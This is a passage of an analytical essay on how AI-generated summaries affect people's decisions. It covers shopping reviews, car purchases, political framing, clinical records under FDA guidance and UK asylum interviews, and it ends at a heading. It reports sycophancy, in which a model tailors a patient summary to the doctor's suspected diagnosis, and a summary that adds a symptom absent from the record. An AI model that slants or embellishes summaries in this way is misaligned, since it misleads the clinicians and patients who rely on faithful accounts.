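| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 26.5% | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.8% | 45.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

Each model summarised 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. The published average of 26.42% covers both, and the average for product reviews alone is 22.4%. Some accounts give 21.86%, from the first version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), which covers only four of the models and has no experiment with people.

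All six models are small or old by current standards. GPT-3.5-turbo powered early versions of ChatGPT, and the largest of the others has 27 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training). Newer models could do much better, although the two most recent of the six, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, changed the sentiment of reviews more often than GPT-3.5-turbo or either Llama model.

One peer reviewer objected that the study didn't compare the models with human summarisers, so readers can't tell whether these rates are unusually high. Alessa and colleagues replied that people could never summarise reviews on the scale that shops need, so the useful question is whether the models' error rate is acceptable. That is reasonable for a shop deciding whether to use a model, but the rates are not evidence that AI distorts reviews more than a human editor would.

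### The direction of the changes

The most common change in the review summaries was from positive to neutral. In Alessa and colleagues' breakdown for four models, this change affected 6% to 7% of summaries by GPT-3.5 and the Llama models and 21% of those by Phi-3. Changes from negative to neutral affected 3% to 7%. For each model, about two-thirds or more of all changes were to neutral.

The changes in the purchase experiment were much rarer. About 4% of each model's summaries turned a neutral or negative review positive. If each of these raised stated purchases by 31.4 points and the other summaries had no effect, the average increase would be 0.04 × 31.4 = 1.3 points. Summaries that turned positive reviews neutral would presumably reduce purchases, so the overall effect could be close to zero or negative even if many shoppers made worse choices.

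### Eighteen attempts to prevent changes

Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways of making the models more reliable, and none worked in every case. For Llama-3-8B, the best of the main methods cut the framing-change rate on reviews from 14.5% to 13.6%. That is nine fewer changes in 1,000 summaries, which could easily be due to chance given how many methods they tried.

This method makes the model less likely to choose negative words, which might suit a shop but is an odd way to make summaries of complaints more faithful. It also increased the share of summaries biased towards the beginning of their source from 7.0% to 18.4%. A summary counted as biased if it was clearly more similar to the first third of the source than to the middle third.

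Prompting the model to be an unbiased summariser, cover every part of the text and preserve its sentiment had little effect. Llama-3-8B's framing-change rate fell from 21.9% to 21.0% on interviews but rose from 14.5% to 15.2% on product reviews.

### Car shoppers and the "AI-Generated" label

Each of these summaries covered a single review, while a summary on a shopping site usually covers many. Shoppers there also spend their own money. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a randomized field experiment that avoided both problems. It ran on a large car sales platform in Asia, where the average car cost about $62,000.

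The experiment ran from November 2024 to August 2025 and divided 152,634 shoppers among seven conditions. One group saw no review summary. The other six saw either a balanced summary, with the car's strengths and weaknesses, or one with only its strengths. For each kind of summary, one group saw no source label, one saw the label "AI-Generated" and one saw the label "Human Editor-Generated". The researchers recorded whether shoppers asked for a dealer consultation and whether they bought a car.

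| Summary on the car's page | Enquiries per 1,000 shopper-car pairs | Purchases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9 | 60 |
| Balanced, no label | 25.1 | 70 |
| Balanced, human label | 24.1 | 97 |
| Balanced, AI label | 29.7 | 38 |
| Strengths only, no label | 27.0 | 85 |
| Strengths only, human label | 27.0 | 110 |
| Strengths only, AI label | 24.7 | 87 |

Each condition had about 70,000 shopper-car pairs (one shopper looking at one model of car) from about 22,000 shoppers. The purchase counts are small, but they are roughly comparable across conditions.

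The comparison between no summary and an unlabelled balanced summary comes closest to measuring Y(1,0) − Y(0,0), the effect of an explanation without a recommendation. Enquiries barely changed, and the difference between 60 and 70 purchases could easily be due to chance. The balanced summary may have told these shoppers little that changed their plans, or it may have persuaded some and put off as many others.

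Leaving out the weaknesses had a clearer effect. Shoppers made significantly more enquiries (27.0 compared with 25.1) after an unlabelled summary of only strengths than after an unlabelled balanced one. They also bought more cars (85 compared with 70), but that difference was not significant.

The largest effects came from the label. Balanced summaries with the AI label drew 18% more enquiries than balanced summaries without a label, but purchases fell from 70 to 38. Both changes were statistically significant. An influx of less serious shoppers would not alone explain the fall in purchases, because it would lower the share of enquiries that led to a purchase but not the number of purchases.

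Choi and colleagues suggest that shoppers assume AI has processed a huge number of reviews, so the label makes both the strengths and the weaknesses more believable. In their account, the strengths lead people to contact a dealer, but the weaknesses matter more when they are about to spend $62,000. In support of this, both effects were stronger for cars with more reviews, where there was more for an AI system to process. But the experiment did not measure what shoppers believed, and other explanations are possible. For example, some may have enquired because they wanted a person to confirm the AI summary's claims.

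The AI label had a different effect on summaries that listed only strengths. Choi and colleagues report that the label reduces enquiries for these summaries but "boosts purchase". That boost is relative to the balanced summary with an AI label, which had only 38 purchases. Strengths-only summaries had 87 purchases with the label and 85 without it, so the label itself made almost no difference.

They conclude that blanket rules requiring AI labels, such as those in the EU's AI Act and China's labelling measures, may backfire. However, their evidence is about the platform's sales, and the study did not measure whether buyers were satisfied. A shopper who decides against a car after learning that it is expensive to maintain may have made a better decision. The study does show that a label can change decisions as much as the content of a summary can, even though the label adds no facts about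 the car.

### Fake reviews in Amazon's summaries

Other evidence from shopping sites suggests that people use summaries in place of reviews. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com, in which AI summaries raised purchase rates and led users to read fewer detailed reviews and look at more hotels. *The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (Li, Nie and colleagues) analysed data from two Chinese deal sites and found that summaries sped up decisions and reduced hesitation. Faster decisions are convenient if the summary is sound, but they give shoppers less chance to notice a bad summary.

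*AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) describes how a summary can go wrong even when the language model misreads nothing. Amazon's system first finds the most common keywords in a product's reviews. It then determines whether the reviews mentioning each keyword are positive or negative, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. Reviews that mention none of the keywords have little influence on the summary.

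This gives fake reviews an advantage. People who write them for money often know little about the product, so they praise the same general qualities, while genuine customers describe their own particular experiences. If W is the number of keywords that a review mentions, Zhai and Ching call fake reviews overrepresented when

E[W | fake] > E[W | genuine],

meaning that the average fake review mentions more keywords than the average genuine one. In their data, fake reviews mentioned 0.40 of Amazon's keywords on average and genuine reviews 0.21. The difference wasn't just a matter of enthusiasm, since genuine five-star reviews mentioned only 0.26.

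Suppose that one in five reviews of a product is fake. On these averages, the fake reviews would supply

(0.2 × 0.40) / (0.2 × 0.40 + 0.8 × 0.21) = 32%

of the keyword mentions, so they would have about half as much influence again as their numbers justify.

Zhai and Ching then looked at 16,851 products, using two rough indicators of fake reviews. One was a low grade from RateBud, a commercial site that rates the credibility of Amazon reviews. The other was whether Amazon sold the product itself, since Amazon very rarely buys fake reviews. Products with low grades had more positive AI summaries than other products with similar ratings in the same search results. A language model estimated how good each product would seem to someone reading its summary, and the difference was only about a tenth of a star. The summary would nearly always keep the same label after a shift that small, so the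 framing-change rate would not capture it.

Sales seem to have moved in the same direction. After Amazon introduced the summaries in August 2023, products with low grades improved their sales ranks by about 20% (uncertainty range about 6% to 33%) relative to comparable products, for example from 10,000th place to 8,000th. Products sold by Amazon fell by about 10% relative to those from other sellers.

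The evidence on sales is much weaker than the evidence on keywords. Amazon did not introduce the summaries at random, so any other change that favoured the same sellers after August 2023 would produce the same pattern. The two groups' ranks were not diverging before then, which strengthens the evidence somewhat. But RateBud's grades date from about two years after the summaries arrived, and they depend partly on how quickly a product gains reviews. Unusually strong sales after August 2023 could therefore have led to a low grade by bringing in reviews quickly.

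Prices provide a better check on the claim about sentiment. Sellers usually refund the people who write fake reviews, so faking reviews of an expensive product costs more. The difference in summary sentiment between Amazon's own products and other sellers' disappeared among products over $100, as expected if fake reviews caused it.

### Historical events and political opinions

Summaries can also influence opinions outside shopping, and one experiment on this did not select extreme cases. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read summaries from Wikipedia or the language model GPT-4o about the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests that called for courses on the history of ethnic minorities. They then gave their views on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

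GPT-4o wrote a default version, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All three were factually accurate. The researchers scored opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.28 |
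| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences were statistically significant. The liberal framing had about the same effect, in standard deviations, as the one-sided search summaries on raw milk and fluoridation. The default version had half that effect, although nobody had asked for a slant. The default result matters more for everyday use because most people who ask a chatbot about a strike do not ask for a political angle.

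However, the default text had a small effect, which was not significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. The liberal framing affected all three groups by similar amounts, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives. The study covers two events and one model. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame a wider range of similar events in a liberal way, but they did not test whether those texts changed readers' opinions.

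The comparison also has no neutral baseline. Wikipedia's editors chose what to include and emphasise too, and no group gave its opinions without reading anything. The result therefore shows that two accurate accounts of the same event can lead to different opinions, but not which account moved people away from the views they already held.

A companion paper, *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), found that people remembered more facts from the AI summaries than from Wikipedia. The advantage held whether or not they knew that AI had written the text, so the label that mattered so much to car buyers made no clear difference to learning. Some of the advantage may come from how the researchers made the texts. In the first of two experiments, which compared an AI summary with a blog post by experts, they gave ChatGPT the test questions and answers and told it to cover them.

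People also remembered more from the politically slanted summaries than from Wikipedia. Readers of the slanted summaries would therefore have scored higher on a test of the facts, even though the summaries shifted their opinions.

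## AI summaries of patient records and the US medical device rule

A doctor who doubts an AI summary of a patient's record may have to search years of notes, letters and test results to check it while the next patient waits. In January 2024, Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan argued in the medical journal *JAMA* that many different summaries of one record can be accurate, and that the differences between them could change care. Healthcare Innovation's *Researchers* (2024) quotes their claim that variations in length, organisation and tone "could all nudge clinician interpretations and subsequent decisions".

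### Several summaries of one record

Goodman asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a small sample of anonymised clinical documents. According to EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization*, repeating the same prompt with the same discharge document produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the patient's history. Language models' output is partly random, so two doctors who request a summary of the same patient may get different ones.

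The summaries also depended on what the doctor seemed to suspect. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions differed in clinically meaningful ways depending on whether the prompt mentioned concern about a heart attack or pneumonia. Goodman and her co-authors call this *sycophancy*, the tendency of a language model to tailor its output to what the user appears to expect. Some tailoring is useful, since a doctor worried about pneumonia wants to know about past lung infections. But the doctor may then treat the summary as independent support for the suspicion that shaped it.

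In their third example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the AI summary added "fever", which was not in the report. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a doctor estimates a 20% chance of pneumonia from the cough and chills, and that fever is twice as common in such patients with pneumonia as in those without it. Adding "fever" raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.5, a probability of 33%, so a doctor who prescribes antibiotics at 30% would now prescribe them.

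The fever example supports a different point from the other two because it is a factual error, which a reader would find by comparing the summary with the report. A reader making the same comparison would find no error in a summary that mentions a patient's heart disease accurately but in the last line.

Goodman and her co-authors measured how much the summaries varied. They inferred the summaries' effect on doctors from older research on framing and called for clinical studies to measure it.

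A pilot at Stanford University (2026) illustrates why it matters which facts a summary includes. Doctors used an AI tool called MedAgentBrief to draft summaries of hospital stays. One draft highlighted a patient's anaemia, which was not central to the stay but which the patient's primary care team needed to know about. A draft that left out the anaemia could have explained just as accurately why the patient was in hospital.

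The Stanford doctors also believed the tool saved them more than 10 minutes per summary, but time logs showed a saving of three minutes at best. If doctors misjudge something as noticeable as their own time, they are unlikely to report reliably whether a summary influenced their treatment decisions.

### Summaries and treatment choices

Many studies of clinical summaries measure something other than decisions. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026), emergency physicians rated one-sentence summaries of 99 visits for accuracy, completeness and usefulness, without knowing whether a physician or a language model had written them. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested how well eight physicians answered questions about patients' charts with and without AI summaries.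 UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool*, a randomized trial with 284 outpatient physicians, focuses on their mental workload.

Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) did measure decisions in *The MedPerturb Dataset*. They took 100 written cases, mostly in the style of medical licensing exams, and had two copies of GPT-4 act out a consultation for each. One played the doctor, and the other played the patient and answered from the written case. GPT-4 then summarized the patient's answers.

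Thirty-six medical students read the cases. Three students judged each version of a case, and none saw two versions of the same case. They decided whether the patient could manage at home, whether the patient should come in for a visit, and whether the patient needed a test, referral or other medical resource. When they read the summaries instead of the original cases, they recommended managing at home over 30% more often and recommended tests and other resources 20% less often. They also agreed less with one another.

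These are large effects, but summarising may not have caused them. For the summary, GPT-4 was instructed to change the text from the first person to the third and leave the content alone. Information could more easily have been lost in the earlier consultation, because the AI doctor stopped asking questions once it was confident of a diagnosis, and the AI patient gave one-sentence answers in everyday language. Students who read the consultation instead of the summary shifted in the same direction.

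Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the AI-written versions obscured or omitted relevant facts, or that people are worse than language models at interpreting model-written text. The first explanation seems more likely to me given how the researchers made the summaries. The result is therefore better evidence about chatbots that interview patients than about tools that condense an existing record. It also doesn't show that the students made worse decisions, because the study had no correct answers to compare them against, and some of the tests the students left out may have been unnecessary.

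In other cases, Gourabathina and colleagues swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the patient sound more uncertain or more expressive. These changes affected the students' choices less than they affected language models' treatment choices. A model that gives different advice about men and women might also emphasise different facts when summarising their records, though the experiment did not test this. If the model did so, a doctor who treats men and women alike could not correct for it, because the doctor would not see what the summary had left out.

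There is also evidence that summaries can improve care plans. In a randomized trial reported in *The Effect of Information Summarisation and Visualisation Versus Access to More Notes* (Steinsbekk, Emén and colleagues, 2026), physicians wrote better case summaries and care plans when they had summarised and visualised information, but not when they only had access to more notes. The trial tested summaries and visual displays together, so it can't separate their effects, but it is a reminder that without a selective summary, doctors often face a record they cannot absorb.

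### A trial that found no difference in doctors' notes

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for changes in decisions during real appointments and found none. They randomly assigned 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China to talk to a chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist, to do so with help from staff, or to go straight to the specialist. For each patient who used it, PreA wrote a report that the specialist read for about 15 seconds before the appointment.

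Appointments were shorter when patients had used PreA alone, at 3.14 minutes compared with 4.41. To check whether specialists were simply adopting the chatbot's conclusions, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes doctors wrote after reading a report from notes they wrote without one. They used two-thirds of a sample of 876 notes for training and the rest for testing.

The classifier's F1 score was 0.57, where

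F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

TP is the number of notes it correctly identified as written with a report, FP is the number it wrongly put in that group, and FN is the number it missed. A perfect classifier scores 1. The score of 0.57 does not mean that it was right 57% of the time. Doctors had seen a report for 576 of the 876 notes, or 66%. Someone who tossed a coin for each note would be right about 66% of the notes they labelled "report" and would find half of all such notes, which gives

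F1 = (2 × 0.66 × 0.5) / (0.66 + 0.5) = 0.57.

Labelling every note "report" would score 0.79. The classifier had therefore learned nothing useful.

This is good evidence that the reports did not change doctors' notes in a large and uniform way, such as by leading doctors to copy the chatbot's phrases. In this trial, doctors read the report on the patient's phone, which already made copying difficult.

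But Tao and colleagues overstate the result by calling it "compelling evidence" that doctors did not directly adopt the chatbot's content. A doctor who reads "probable asthma" and writes "asthma" has adopted a suggestion, but the note looks like any other note about asthma. If reports led to more tests for some patients and fewer for others, the notes as a whole might still look the same. The classifier was also unlikely to detect a rare effect, even one that was serious for the patients affected.

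Tao and colleagues separately compared the numbers of diagnoses, tests and treatments that doctors recorded, and again found no significant differences. However, these counts would not show whether a doctor had replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

The sample was also fairly small for this purpose. With about 300 notes in each group, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 12 percentage points in a yes-or-no decision that doctors answer "yes" half the time, but it could easily miss a five-point difference. About a quarter to a third of the notes also had nothing recorded for the history, diagnosis or tests, depending on the item.

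When doctors did record a diagnosis, it agreed with PreA's report at least 92% of the time. The chatbot may usually have been right, or doctors may usually have followed it. Tao and colleagues could have distinguished these possibilities by having the control group use PreA too, but withholding the reports from their doctors. Agreement with the withheld reports would then have been the baseline.

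The reports included preliminary diagnoses, suggested tests and treatment recommendations, so the trial compared Y(1,1) with Y(0,0) and did not test summaries without recommendations. Of the 72 specialists who found PreA useful for their decisions, 63 named its diagnostic suggestions as one of its most valuable features.

### The four criteria

US law makes a sharp distinction between software that supports a doctor's judgement and software that is a medical device. Companies generally need the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to clear or approve a device before they can sell it, unless the device is exempt. In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which took some decision support software out of the legal definition of a device. The software must meet four criteria:

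1. It is not intended to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment that takes measurements.
2. It is intended to display, analyse or print medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It is intended to support or provide recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
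4. It is intended to let the professional independently review the basis for those recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the current guidance on how the agency interprets these criteria. It isn't legally binding, but a company that ignores it risks selling an unauthorised device.

The first two criteria concern the software's inputs. A program that reads a radiologist's written report can meet them, but one that analyses the scan cannot. Software that marks mammograms is therefore a device, even though a mark does not state a diagnosis. A single blood glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of readings from a continuous monitor counts as a pattern.

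Software for patients does not meet the third criterion and, under the FDA's interpretation, neither does software that replaces or directs a professional's judgement. Software that gives a professional a list of treatment options can meet it, even if the list is ranked.

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that developers tell doctors what information the software uses, how they developed and tested it, and what is unknown or missing for the patient. In one of its examples, a tool that lists treatments for kidney failure passes because it identifies the clinical guidelines behind the list, shows how the patient matches them, and indicates when expected information is missing from the record. Another tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram report. Although its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, it fails because it does not show the doctor which variables influenced its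 suggestions.

The fourth criterion therefore relies on explanations to guard against overreliance, though in some experiments where people assessed moles or business proposals, written reasons made them follow bad advice more often. The criterion also concerns whether doctors *can* review the basis for a recommendation, and they may not do so.

### A summary with no recommendation

An AI summary of a patient's written record easily meets the first two criteria. The FDA lists "patient data reports and summaries" among the functions that meet the third. The agency says that software that only displays or prints medical information may fall under separate exclusions and does not count as decision support. A language model also selects and rewords the record, so its developer would probably have to rely on the four criteria.

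The fourth criterion is hard to apply here because it requires doctors to be able to review the basis for the software's recommendations, and this software makes none. On one reading, the summary meets the criterion automatically. A more cautious developer might link each sentence to the note it came from, which would help a doctor check what the summary includes but not find what it omits.

The FDA mentions omissions mainly in the software's inputs. It says that recommendations should rest on inputs that "do not omit material information", and that the software should report missing data. But a tool can read the entire record and still leave the anaemia out of its half-page summary. The four criteria don't require developers to test whether a summary's length, order or tone changes what doctors do. The FDA says only that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their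 software meets the fourth criterion.

A University of Maryland School of Medicine statement on the *JAMA* article quotes a description of the FDA's earlier guidance as "an unintentional 'roadmap'" for avoiding device regulation. The article argued that a summary gives doctors general language rather than a specific prediction or numerical estimate of disease, so even a sophisticated summary tool would not clearly be a device.

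They were most concerned about tools that let doctors write their own prompts. According to EHRIntelligence, they wanted the FDA to state that a prompt such as "summarize my patient's history relevant to the risk of heart failure" makes a language model function as a device. The reply is likely to imply a recommendation. If the summary lists swollen ankles, breathlessness and an earlier heart attack, a doctor can probably infer that the risk is high without the model stating it. The January 2026 guidance does not address prompts, and it mentions AI only as one of several methods that software might use.

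Even if a summary tool meets all four criteria, the Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring it back under device regulation after finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. The Secretary must give notice and allow a period for comment. The finding also requires evidence of likely harm, which is hard to obtain if nobody has to measure how summaries affect treatment.

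### What changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the four criteria in September 2022 and replaced it on January 6, 2026. The table applies both versions to several outputs a doctor might see. Each tool is assumed to meet any criterion not at issue.

| Output | 2022 guidance | January 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of the written record, no recommendation | Not a device | Not a device |
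| Ranked list of treatment options | Not a device | Not a device |
| Summary of a radiologist's findings, with one diagnosis | Device | Device, but no enforcement if only one diagnosis is clinically appropriate |
| The same summary, made by analysing the scan | Device | Device |
| Risk of future cardiovascular events | Device | Device, but no enforcement |
| Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Device | Device |

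The revised guidance kept the same rule for summaries without recommendations. Its biggest change was to the rule for single recommendations. In the earlier guidance, FDA (2022) treated software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a particular disease, as directing the doctor, so the software failed the third criterion.

Under the guidance, software that gives a single recommendation still fails the third criterion, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The law firm Covington describes this correctly in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The law firm Cooley is not quite accurate when it writes in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that such software can now be "non-device" software.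 The distinction matters to developers because the FDA could change its enforcement policy without Congress changing the law.

Covington also points out that the FDA does not define "clinically appropriate". The agency seems to read the term generously, since its examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that assigns a patient with chronic back pain to either conservative treatment or a surgical specialist. Doctors could reasonably disagree about many such patients, so it seems unlikely that only one option would be appropriate in every case.

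Law firms also disagreed about how the FDA now treats software for time-critical decisions. In 2022, the agency said that such software failed both the third and the fourth criterion. Cooley wrote on January 20, 2026 that the agency "now spreads that analysis" across the two. On January 8, Polsinelli wrote in National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) that the FDA had removed most of the time-critical language from the third criterion, and suggested that a remaining mention might be an oversight.

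Polsinelli was right. The FDA reissued the guidance on January 29 to delete that language. Faruq and Deoras (2026), who both work at the agency, confirm in their slides for a public webinar in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, that time pressure no longer counts under the third criterion but still counts under the fourth. Cooley's reading is understandable, because several of the FDA's examples are both specific and urgent, and the agency says they fail "Criterion 3 or 4" without separating the reasons.

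Software for urgent decisions is still a device, because software must meet all four criteria to be exempt. The urgency test is part of the fourth criterion, so such software is also outside the new enforcement policy, which covers only software that fails the third criterion alone. The FDA will therefore enforce device requirements for a 24-hour cardiovascular risk score but not for a long-term one.

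The FDA based its time-critical rule on the concern that a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. The same concern applies to summaries, which doctors often use because they don't have time to read the record. Golchini and colleagues studied one-sentence summaries that emergency physicians use to make rapid decisions. By the FDA's reasoning, a tool that writes these for urgent cases might fail the fourth criterion even if it makes no recommendation. None of the examples in the guidance covers such a tool.

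The third change is to the FDA's discussion of automation bias, which the agency moved from the third criterion to the fourth, as Cooley says, but also cut in part. In 2022, the FDA wrote that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer than when it gives a list of options or complete information. The new guidance omits this and keeps only the claim that urgency increases automation bias. A warning about single answers would have been hard to reconcile with the FDA's decision to relax enforcement against them.

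The evidence does not contradict the deleted claim. In the experiment on reporting illegal social media posts, people who saw arguments for several provisions avoided far more of the AI's mistakes than people who saw one suggestion.

The FDA's definition of automation bias includes omission errors, such as a doctor failing to treat anaemia that a summary left out. But the agency uses this definition to interpret a criterion about recommendations, so it is unclear whether the FDA would apply it to a summary that makes no recommendation.

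### The case for the change

Critics had objected to the 2022 guidance on legal grounds from the start. The law firm King & Spalding argued in *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance* that the FDA had added conditions to the third criterion that are not in the statute. This argument is strong, because the third criterion refers to "supporting or providing recommendations" and does not mention how many options the software must offer or how quickly the doctor must act. Both concerns fit more naturally under the fourth criterion, which is about whether doctors rely primarily on the software.

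Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports a further, practical objection, that the old rule made developers "engineer artificial choice" even where clinical guidelines pointed to a single best option. If only one antibiotic is suitable, adding two unsuitable ones to the list does not help the doctor think, and it may do harm if a tired doctor picks one.

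Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner, and others worried that developers would limit what their products could do to avoid device regulation. A company with a model that could identify the likely diagnosis might sell a version that only summarises the record. Doctors would lose a useful answer, but the summary could still influence them through what it emphasised.

Cooley objects to the FDA's concern about automation bias because doctors make urgent decisions throughout their work, and because the FDA supports the concern with only one paper, from 2004, before smartphones were widely used. The FDA could have cited better evidence, but newer studies still find that people follow bad advice from AI, so the paper's age is little reason to doubt the problem.

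The new guidance also asks developers to disclose less. In 2022, the FDA asked for a summary of the software's logic or methods. It now asks for the "general approach", in enough detail for the intended user. Polsinelli notes that some people had questioned whether developers of sophisticated AI tools could provide the fuller description. But a doctor who is told only that a language model condensed the notes would not learn what the summary left out of this patient's history.

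Another addition is advice to avoid information overload by "prioritizing the most decision-relevant information" when presenting the basis for a recommendation. This is sensible because a doctor can't review 50 pages in a short appointment, but it means the software or its developer decides which facts matter most. The evidence is meant as a safeguard against relying on the recommendation, yet the way it is selected could itself lead the doctor towards that recommendation.

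### Goodman and Morgan's reply

Nine days after the new guidance came out, Goodman and Morgan (2026) responded with *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*. They are "cautiously enthusiastic" about what AI could do for patients who struggle to get care. But they worry that many tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories could now reach clinics without FDA review, before anyone has studied how the tools should pass information to doctors.

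They compare this to a hand-off between doctors at the end of a shift, a well-known source of medical errors. A chatbot that interviews a patient before an appointment gives its summary to a doctor who was not there. Even a doctor who took part in a consultation may not remember it well enough to notice what an AI summary has missed. The hand-off format that works best between two people may also not be the best between a chatbot and a doctor.

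Goodman and Morgan argue that making the AI's output explainable and traceable, as the fourth criterion encourages, does not settle how much information to give or how to present it. They ask whether doctors do better with bullet points or with short summaries that have key facts in bold, and whether AI should list many possible diagnoses or only the most likely ones. Doctors could miss something important if they get too little information, and too much could hide it or lead to unnecessary tests.

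This is more persuasive than the original argument in *JAMA* because it proposes testing whether differences in presentation have large effects, rather than assuming they do. Goodman and Morgan suggest small controlled studies with synthetic records, followed by larger trials that track doctors' real decisions and what happens to their patients.

Because language models' output varies randomly, some of this research could be fairly cheap. A hospital's system could write two summaries of each record, have a clinician or a second system confirm both are accurate, and show the doctor one at random. Researchers could then compare the tests and treatments that followed. To detect a rise from 50% to 55% in how often doctors order a particular test, they would need about 1,560 patients for each version, assuming one patient's result does not depend on another's.

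However, hospitals that buy their summary tools may not be able to run such a trial without the vendor's help. Goodman and Morgan expect AI companies to hold much of the necessary data, which they would have to share voluntarily.

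## AI summaries of asylum interviews in the UK

Since April 2026, the Home Office, the UK interior ministry that decides asylum claims, has given its caseworkers AI summaries of asylum interviews. A doctor who notices a gap in a summary can ask the patient about it, but a caseworker is reading about an interview that is already over and that a colleague may have conducted.

### The two tools

In the main asylum interview, claimants explain why they fear persecution at home. The transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses a language model to extract information from the transcript and write a short document about the claim. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), the tool is meant to help caseworkers get to know a case, or return to one, more quickly. It does not recommend granting or refusing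 the claim. The designers left references to the transcript out of the pilot version to keep it simple, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

A companion tool, Asylum Policy Search, covers conditions in the claimant's country. Caseworkers type questions into a chat window, and the tool finds and summarises passages from the Home Office's country notes. Those notes already condense other material, so Open Rights Group, in *Digital Privacy*, calls the results "summaries of summaries". This tool does not recommend an outcome either, and caseworkers still have to open the full note.

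Open Rights Group is a British digital rights organisation that campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. In October 2026 it published *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the results of a six-month investigation. The report says that the search and summary tools both run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and that all caseworkers had the search tool from July 2025 and the summaries from April 2026. A newer model might make fewer factual errors, but its summaries would still have to leave out most of the interview.

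### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tried out the summaries in two asylum units, from May to June and from September to October 2024. In the first period, 60 caseworkers had summaries and 15 did not. In the second, 45 had them and 15 did not. Across both periods, caseworkers logged 334 cases with summaries and 95 without. A separate pilot of the search tool ran from October to December, with 50 caseworkers using it and 30 without.

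Caseworkers with summaries spent an average of 23 minutes (32%) less reviewing each transcript, which implies about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The search tool saved an average of 37 minutes per case. However, caseworkers logged their own times, and the Home Office does not say it assigned them to groups at random.

Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it. They removed 9% as inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those claims in the usual way. This was a responsible way to treat real claims, but because caseworkers saw only approved summaries, the pilot could not show what happens when they read a bad one.

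The 23-minute saving also doesn't count the specialists' time. To find out whether a summary has missed something important, a specialist has to read the transcript. If that takes 72 minutes, it is about three times as long as the summary saves. The Home Office could not have kept this check for every case and still saved time overall.

Even with approved summaries, 23% of users were not fully confident in the information. This figure is a rough estimate, since it corresponds to six of the 26 people who answered the survey after the first period. In the same survey, 77% felt the summary helped them understand a case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information.

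The Home Office published no grant rates. It reports that outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly between the groups, and that the pilot was too small to test all other characteristics fully. Assuming that half of claims succeed, even a comparison using all 429 logged cases could reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more, so it would probably not have shown an effect if the summaries changed one decision in twenty.

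The Home Office assessed decision quality by having reviewers check a sample of decisions from both groups. They upheld a similar proportion in each, but the Home Office does not give the proportions or the sample size. These reviews may not be very reliable. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) reports that when senior caseworkers checked the work of the specialists who assess decisions, they rated only 28% of it satisfactory in the year to March 2025, which included the pilots. Inconsistent reviewing would make it harder to detect a real difference between the two groups.

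In 11 interviews after the second period, no caseworker felt that a summary had influenced a decision. This is weak evidence about what the tool did, because users can misjudge a tool's effects, as the Stanford doctors did when they overestimated how much time theirs saved. The Home Office concludes in one place that the tool "did not appear" to affect quality and in another that it did not affect it. The evidence supports only the first wording. In defence of the pilot, Norris (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum* that a Cabinet Office evaluation team had agreed its methods. The Home Office also recommended a full evaluation after the rollout.

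### Checks after the rollout

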